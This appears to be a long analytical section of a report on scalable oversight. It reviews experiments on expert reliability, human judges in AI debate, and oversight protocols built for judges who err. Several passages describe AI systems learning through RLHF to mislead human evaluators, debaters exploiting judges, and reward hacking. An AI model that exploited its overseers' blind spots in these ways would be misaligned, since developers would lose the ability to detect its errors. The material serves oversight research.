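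People therefore still have to read the statement, but it is short, and they had good reasons to trust this one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his argument. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that supplied it, which also proved a classic theorem about prime numbers. A badly wrong definition of zeta would probably have caused problems in that proof. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions, but its statements of that hypothesis were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that two of them would be false without a strict inequality.

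Computers can find some faulty statements too. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs and prove that they meet a formal specification, warns that human review can miss impossible or contradictory specifications. Its agents can submit a checked proof that no program could meet the specification. But this doesn't help when a specification can be met but describes the wrong behavior. For example, if a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A person has to notice that the specification doesn't require the program to keep the items.

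Most claims in a research report can't go through this process. For example, "The sample is representative" has no agreed formal statement. To write one, someone would have to decide which differences between the sample and the population matter, which is what the reviewers disagreed about.

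## What more time and reflection do to expert judgment

Scalable oversight relies on the assumption that careful people with enough time will reach the same answer about claims that no program can check. Doctors, conference organizers and psychologists have tested parts of this assumption by having experts judge the same case twice, judge it in separate groups, reflect before answering or argue with one another for weeks.

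Judges who start out divided may converge on the truth, converge on a shared error or keep disagreeing. Suppose ten reviewers split five to five over whether a survey's sample is representative, and a month later all ten say that it is. Their agreement doesn't show whether they found the truth or talked one another into a mistake, so outside evidence, such as a census, is needed to tell.

### The same expert, twice

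The same expert may judge the same case differently at different times. Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues (2010), in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, had four radiologists classify lung scans from 65 patients as normal or abnormal, and then classify them again at least six months later. The radiologists changed their verdicts on 11, 14, 15 and 21 of the scans, or almost a quarter on average. The one who changed most often didn't regularly read chest scans.

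The study reports kappas of 0.48 to 0.83 for these repeat readings and concludes that the interpretations are reproducible. But the kappas look too high for the counts. The most consistent radiologist gave the same verdict on 83% of scans, and chance would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa should be about 0.66, not 0.83. The published kappas may be based on more detailed findings than normal or abnormal.

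These changes could come from occasional errors on any scan or from a subset of scans that the radiologist cannot decide. If each reading independently departs from her settled view with probability e, two readings differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A difference rate of 23% then makes e about 13%, and a majority of three readings would depart from her settled view only about 5% of the time. But the rate would also be 23% if she were certain about 54% of the scans and guessed at random between two answers on the rest, which rereading would never settle. Even a settled view could be wrong, and the study had no confirmed diagnoses to compare it with.

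Expert judgment is much less stable on some cases than on others. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies months after first diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of samples with abnormal cells that weren't cancer.

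A second look can also reveal what the first one missed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 1993 study in which reviewers reread the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know about the later diagnosis, and in 75% when they did. The lower figure is a better guide to what rereading can achieve, because a judge won't normally know the outcome, and hindsight may have made harmless marks look suspicious.

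Averaging one person's repeated estimates can help too. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess. Guessing again immediately gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and guessing again after three weeks gave roughly a third.

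The delay helps because a person who has forgotten her first guess is less likely to repeat its errors. By the formula for correlated judges, two guesses whose errors have correlation ρ are worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent guesses, which is 1.05 if ρ is 0.9 and 1.33 if it is 0.5. However, a person who has always believed that most airports are American will guess too high every time, and averaging her guesses won't help.

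### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

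| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of papers. They would have disagreed on about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The 23% figure counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate to 27%.

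Discussion barely brought the two committees closer to agreement. When authors first saw the reviews in 2021, the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. After authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, some reviewers changed their scores, but the correlation rose only to 0.586. The rise may have been small partly because some authors replied more carefully to the committee that had scored them higher. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so unanimity within one committee did not guarantee that another would agree.

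Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions to explain them, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. Respondents considered the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed. More time could have led those committees to agree on the right answer, but it would probably help less where committees disagreed about how much a contribution was worth.

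Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper.

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

If those opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers would reduce their variance from 1.27 to 0.42, and the correlation between two committees' averages would be 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. (Cortes and Lawrence compare 0.55 with a prediction of 0.50, which is the correlation their model implies between two single reviewers, not two committees.) Perhaps reviewers who discuss a paper persuade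 one another of a view that another committee wouldn't reach.

More consistent committees wouldn't necessarily make better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers only by counting their references. They also compared review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they provide evidence from outside the committees.

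Doctors also disagree most about borderline cases. In Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues' *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience independently diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. But they were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions that were finally diagnosed as non-invasive melanoma, an early form of the cancer.

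The most experienced of the eight pathologists chose the final label for the 72 lesions without a majority. This pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and non-invasive melanoma least often, so the ground truth for the hardest cases came from one person whose diagnoses differed noticeably from the others'.

### Philosophers asked to reflect

If careful thought makes judgments stable, it should reduce the influence of irrelevant details such as the order of questions. Moral philosophers are a good test because they think about difficult cases professionally. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of familiar moral cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other academics. Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist this influence.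 It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one case, someone can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In a second case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each action from 1 to 7 for how good or bad it was. When the switch case came first, 24% gave both actions the same rating. When the push case came first, 45% did.

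Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. Reflection changed their answers, with 39% rating the two actions equally, compared with 54% of the others. (These figures include a version in which a trap door drops someone in front of the boxcar.) But the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who specialized in ethics, claimed expertise on these cases or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

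Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and philosophers had to choose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving everyone. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved.

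One objection is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. The different answers could then be reasonable, but this doesn't explain the effect of order in the boxcar cases.

General principles may be more stable than verdicts on particular cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also seemed to influence whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect: 62% accepted it after one order and 46% after the other. In the larger follow-up, the figures were 62% and 59%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about particular cases.

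These experiments support the worry that an idealized person's conclusions could depend on the order in which she encounters information. An oversight method could vary the order and average the results, but the average would depend on which orders it included. Still, 98 seconds is very little time to reflect, and the order might matter less to someone who spent a day comparing the two boxcar cases.

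### When discussion and extra time help

Discussion can greatly improve accuracy when a question has a definite answer. UK AISI cites a 2018 experiment in which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. A likely reason is that averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, while people in a discussion can point out a fact or a better way to estimate the answer.

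The benefit can be even larger when one person can show the others why an answer is right. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

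In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. By contrast, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve students' performance on such puzzles.

More time may help less on its own. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer the bat-and-ball problem quickly and then again without time pressure. Most people were still wrong the second time, and those who were right had often been right from the start. This suggests people need a reason to doubt their first answer, and another person can supply one. The experts in *DeepFact* also did much better when they had specific challenges to respond to.

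Discussion can also lead experts to discard a correct minority view. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* reviews studies in which two doctors read the same images. In one study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, discussion led readers to dismiss extra false alarms, but also most of the extra cancers that a second reader had found.

| | Cancers detected | False alarms among patients without cancer |
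|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 33% | 8% |
| Two radiologists reading independently | 46% | 13% |
| Two radiologists reaching a consensus together | 37% | 8% |

Clearer instructions can improve agreement without extra deliberation. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* used diagnoses by 187 pathologists to compare two editions of the written criteria for judging how advanced a melanoma is. The pathologists' agreement with the reference answer for the earliest stage of invasive melanoma rose from 44% under the older edition to 54% under the newer one.

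UK AISI's agenda also includes the question of whether raters can learn how much time to spend on each judgment. It cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. Suppose an extra hour raises a rater's accuracy from 99% to 99.5% on an easy question, from 70% to 85% on a moderately hard one and from 50% to 51% on a very hard one. The hour is best spent on the moderately hard question. But a rater can't always tell how hard a question is, because a misleading one may look easy.

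### Months of argument about AI risk

From June to October 2022, 169 people in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament estimated and debated threats to humanity. Some were experts in those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Nobody can yet check these estimates. Participants could earn money for persuading others, but the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds.

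The tournament wasn't a strong test of extended argument. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another thought written comment threads were poorly suited to such complex topics.

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, in which people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. Participants read background material, talked by video and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

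| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap between the sceptical and concerned groups narrowed by about a fifth, but many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They also agreed on some related questions. For example, the median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

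In theory, ideally rational people shouldn't disagree like this. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes Robert Aumann's theorem that two such people with the same prior probabilities must have equal current estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. The theorem is hard to apply here because it assumes identical priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that have died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

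Bayes' rule shows why different starting points matter:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. An estimate of 0.1% rises to about 1%, and one of 25% rises to about 77%. The gap in percentage points widens even though both groups responded correctly. Evidence that is a million times more likely if a catastrophe is coming would raise both estimates to at least 99.9%. Thinking longer helps people find implications they had missed, but it may not supply evidence that strong. The participants also found few questions whose answers would provide such evidence soon. One of the best they identified is expected to close only about 5% of the gap when it is answered in 2030.

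Adversaries in other fields report somewhat more change in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned that the two sides' theories held under different conditions, which is progress even if neither side gave up its theory.

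The tournament also shows that agreement between the two groups wouldn't have been enough to make their forecasts accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with 38 outcomes now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress and were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so a compromise between their forecasts would still have been wrong.

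The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't clearly beat a simple continuation of current trends. But accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't yet show which group to believe about 2100.

### From eighty hours to unlimited time

Idealized judgment allows unlimited time, but the reflection in these studies lasted between a minute and a few months. The radiologists who reread scans after six months did not spend that time thinking about them. Real participants also get tired and bored. One forecasting tournament participant recalled engaging less than they had wanted because they were losing motivation. A judge who never got tired might settle disagreements that real people give up on.

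Short studies can't show where longer reflection would lead. The gap in the AI risk project fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9 in eight weeks. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every eight weeks, it would fall below one point in a little over two years. But the same drop would also fit a gap that levels off at 15 points. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to measure the same people's views several more times, and events in the meantime could change those views for reasons unrelated to reflection.

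Longer reflection could also create new disagreements. Two people who agree on a transit design after an hour might study it for a year and discover that they disagree about how much future residents' interests should count. Studies that recruit only people who already disagree can't detect this, so researchers would also need to follow people who agree at first and see whether they still agree after more thought.

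## Human judges in oversight experiments

An AI system could give a judge a reason to doubt her first answer by arguing against it. Researchers test how well this works by asking people questions whose answers the researchers already know, and measuring how often people answer correctly with AI help.

The early debate experiments mostly used hard questions about long passages of text. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer them. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same for both human and weaker AI judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used only AI judges, found that debate didn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Elasky,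 Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of debate's early gains came from debaters retrieving evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. The debaters had no passage of text that was hidden from the judges. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the number of judges who chose true and false statements roughly equal, so about half started from a false belief.

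Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The judge read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In a separate experiment, judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to defend either the true statement or the false one.

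| | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judges with the true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would also have risen, because the group started below 50%, but right and wrong judges would have been equally likely to switch. With the single adviser, 16 of the 39 judges who started wrong switched, as did 18 of the 41 who started right, so the adviser changed many minds without making judges more accurate. The adviser also raised their average confidence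 from 57 to 73 out of 100.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

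### What it means to be right 57.6% of the time

Random guessing would pick the right statement half the time, so 57.6% is a low score. With 92 judges, its 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it made them better than chance.

Even a slight lean towards the truth could be useful. If every judge had a 57.6% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, a majority of about 115 judges would be right 95% of the time. However, the judges who began with the false belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate. If that is their true rate, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate, as the jury theorem predicts. A system trained on their verdicts would also earn more reward for defending the false statement than the true one. (With only 45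 such judges, their true rate could be above 50%.)

The theory of debate usually assumes judges with an error rate far below 42%. Even the weaker assumption is that a judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions.

Real overseers might do much better than these judges, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did. The judges were laypeople who read about 600 words and were told not to look anything up. But the questions were also simple enough that someone who knew the facts could answer at once, whereas judging a research report also requires long chains of reasoning.

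The answer key may also be unreliable, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside experts checked them. For example, one of the general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ, so some judges the researchers counted as wrong may have used a stricter definition.

### Juries of people and of AI models

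Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. After collecting the answers, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 45 groups (62.5%). With votes weighted by confidence, 47 groups were right (65.3%), up from 33 before the debate. This was the best result for people in the study, but a difference of two groups is weak evidence that weighting helps.

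The group's makeup mattered much more. With weighted voting, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. The overall accuracy of 65.3% comes from an equal number of each kind of group. If 80% of the available judges had started with the false belief, about 90% of randomly chosen groups would have had a majority who did, and accuracy would have fallen to roughly 49%, assuming the same two rates applied.

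Discussion made little difference to judges' accuracy in one experiment, where groups of two to four talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%, but their confidence kept rising, from 66 to 71. Unlike the groups in Buenos Aires that benefited from talking, these judges had all read the same short debate and may have had little to add.

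Discussion did more harm in panels of AI judges. The researchers told copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief and put them in panels of three or seven. In panels of three, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same tendency.

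In panels that mixed models and personas, panelists in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The copies with the false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly. Discussion changed few of the human judges' answers, and about as many changed for the worse as for the better.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

People may be harder to correct when they already have strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides using reference sources, and each participant could question them between rounds. In other sessions, a single copy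 argued for a side the researchers had picked at random.

| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. But among sceptics, its advantage over the single adviser was small enough to be due to chance. The same 68 people provided all 896 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than if each session had involved a different person.

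Judges had a better sense of how confident to be after a debate than with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives that a claim is true and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 with a single adviser, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time.

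The single adviser's results depended heavily on which side it had to defend. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Random assignment made it argue for a falsehood about half the time, but an AI system that chose its own side would usually do so less often. If these two rates held, an adviser that argued for the truth on just over 70% of claims would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy. Debate's advantage here therefore partly reflects how often the adviser had to argue for falsehoods.

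### People who know something the AI doesn't

In a different kind of experiment, people can see which answer the AI system really favours. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported that people who could chat with an imperfect AI assistant did better on hard multiple-choice questions than either people or the assistant did alone. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a more knowledgeable system just by questioning it.

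In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the assistant.

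That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 70% of those 30 and 70% of the rest. If she answers the 30 herself and copies the assistant on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. But if the assistant's 70 right answers include all 30 that she knows, she adds nothing. The benefit shrinks as AI systems learn more of what people know.

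The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The assistant also helped people on a reading task, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and result.

They then ran two experiments in which people were unlikely to know more than the AI system. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the system answered 75% of them correctly. In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with the system, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Half of them also saw arguments for both possible answers, which didn't significantly improve their results overall, but they did better on questions the system got wrong.

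In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw the AI system's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and had a suggested time of about 20 minutes to check it online. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to research. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. If everyone used the suggested time, the research took about 1,700 hours in total. Ten other people who used only web searches were right 73% of the time.

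Participants' research also made them more confident in the AI system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. The same could easily happen to someone checking a 300-claim research report, because most of the claims they look up will be correct.

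A judge's overall accuracy can hide differences that matter for oversight. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. A judge who accepts every answer scores 75% but catches no mistakes. A judge who catches 10 of the 25 wrong answers but rejects 11 of the right ones scores 74%, even though only this judge provides information about which answers are wrong.

In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight beyond the simple methods they tested. But in 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped people more than a single modern AI adviser that argued for the answer it favoured. The experiments on unfamiliar technology and COVID-19 didn't make that comparison, because the researchers chose which side the adviser argued.

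### What training does to a judge's errors

These experiments measured how often judges go wrong on questions that researchers chose. In training, however, the AI system learns to avoid mistakes that the judge penalises, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly those the judge misses.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers from an untrained model are flawed. Ninety have an obvious flaw, which a reviewer catches 95% of the time, and the other 10 have a subtle flaw, which she catches 10% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind of flaw in proportion to how often she catches it.

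| | Answers with obvious flaws | Answers with subtle flaws | Share of flawed answers she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 13.5% |
| After one round | 4.5 | 9 | 62% |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 8.1 | 88% |

Training has removed more than nine tenths of the model's flaws, but the reviewer now misses 88% of those that remain, although her ability hasn't changed. Developers who still relied on the 13.5% miss rate they measured at the start would expect her to miss about one of the eight remaining flawed answers, but she misses about seven.

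Some flaws might even become more common, because training can compound a difference in approval rates that looks small in a single experiment. Suppose that reviewers approve 60% of cautious, accurate answers and 70% of answers that overstate their certainty, and that each round of training multiplies each kind's share in proportion to its approval rate. If overconfident answers start at 1% of the total, they will make up half after about 30 rounds.

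Debate can leave human judges open to bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing one side's style of argument shifted 369 people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. They chose debates in which the change had already swayed at least one AI judge.

Some experimental evidence indicates that training exploits such weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Models trained instead on a reward based on the true answers became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or even fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers also rose much less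 than under the imperfect reward, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem.

AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In an example from *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, an AI research agent testing whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals names the file scheming_test.py. The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

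Later experiments often expose errors that reviewers miss, which lets scientists recover from them. The paper argues that developers can't count on this when they assess whether a powerful AI system is safe, since a wrong assessment could lead them to deploy a dangerous one before anyone finds the error. This argument is about future systems, and many of the mistakes current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

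### What an opponent can add

Debate is meant to counter this selection by rewarding a second AI system for pointing out what the judge would miss. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose an opponent exposes half of the subtle flaws the reviewer would overlook, and the reviewer believes it. Her chance of catching a subtle flaw would rise from 10% to 55%, and about two answers with subtle flaws would remain after two rounds of training, instead of eight. But the remaining flaws would be mostly those that neither the reviewer nor the opponent can spot.

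The benefit depends on what the judge does with the opponent's objections. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model judging the stronger one's answers. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly any more likely to reject a right one. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judge also checked less for itself once it had the critic's objections, which it treated as testimony. A human judge who accepts or dismisses objections without checking them could lose the benefit in the same way.

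People gave better answers after a debate than before it in experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. This is evidence in debate's favour, particularly because the single adviser produced no overall improvement in either study. But it doesn't show that debate is better than other ways of using the same time. Judges might have found the answer faster by searching the web for supersonic flights than by reading the debate.

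The debaters in both studies were also general-purpose models that had never trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters, but with AI judges. In one, training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training by debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task properly) compared with standard training on AI feedback. A similar experiment with human judges would have to keep measuring the judges' accuracy as the debaters improved, because accuracy at the start is a poor guide to the errors that debaters will learn to exploit.

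## Oversight protocols designed for judges who err

The original theory of debate assumed a judge who never makes mistakes, but the human judges in the experiments made many. Newer protocols allow for limited errors, either by assuming that the judge is wrong on only a small share of questions or by accepting only arguments whose conclusions hold even if the judge gets a few answers wrong. The second approach rejects some true claims because no argument that robust exists for them.

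### Errors in unknown places

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a limit on human error that theorists could build protocols around. He assumed that the human oracle H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, although nobody knows which ones. (If developers know that people misjudge a certain kind of question, they can deal with it in some other way.) He wanted an assumption that was plausible from the start, that experiments could test and that led to useful protocols.

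In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and change the judge's answers to them however he likes.

Suppose Alice defends an unsound report and would normally win because the judge misreads a few of its claims. Bob can choose exactly those claims and replace the judge's answers with the right ones. He may change answers on at most a fraction ε of μ, and the judge's errors make up no more than that, so he can always correct them all. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds after any change he is allowed to make. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

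For example, suppose the questions are the 300 claims in a research report, μ gives them equal weight, and ε is 1%. Bob can overwrite three answers. If Alice says the report is sound because all 300 claims are right, Bob can change one answer and she loses, even if they are all right. If she argues that the conclusion holds as long as at least 250 claims are right, and the judge accepts 290, Bob can only reduce that to 287, so Alice wins.

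Bob can't write down a list that covers every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether he objects to each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he can't adapt his objections to the debate. Developers enforce the limit on objections, ε, by asking him random questions from μ. With ε at 1%, the limit allows about 10 objections in a sample of 1,000 questions, so a Cliff who objects to 5% of questions would exceed it with about 50. Irving thought it could be very hard for Cliff to have good objections ready before seeing how the debate will go, and was unsure how well the rule works when the debaters' abilities are limited.

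### The questions that debaters choose

The value of ε depends on whether μ covers the questions people normally encounter or those that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warned that these two sets of questions could be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on one in 200 of the questions she normally sees, and that all her mistakes come from taking a correlation to be causal. A debater trained to win could steer every debate towards a question of that kind. Her error rate in debates could then approach 100%, even though it would still be 0.5% on normal questions.

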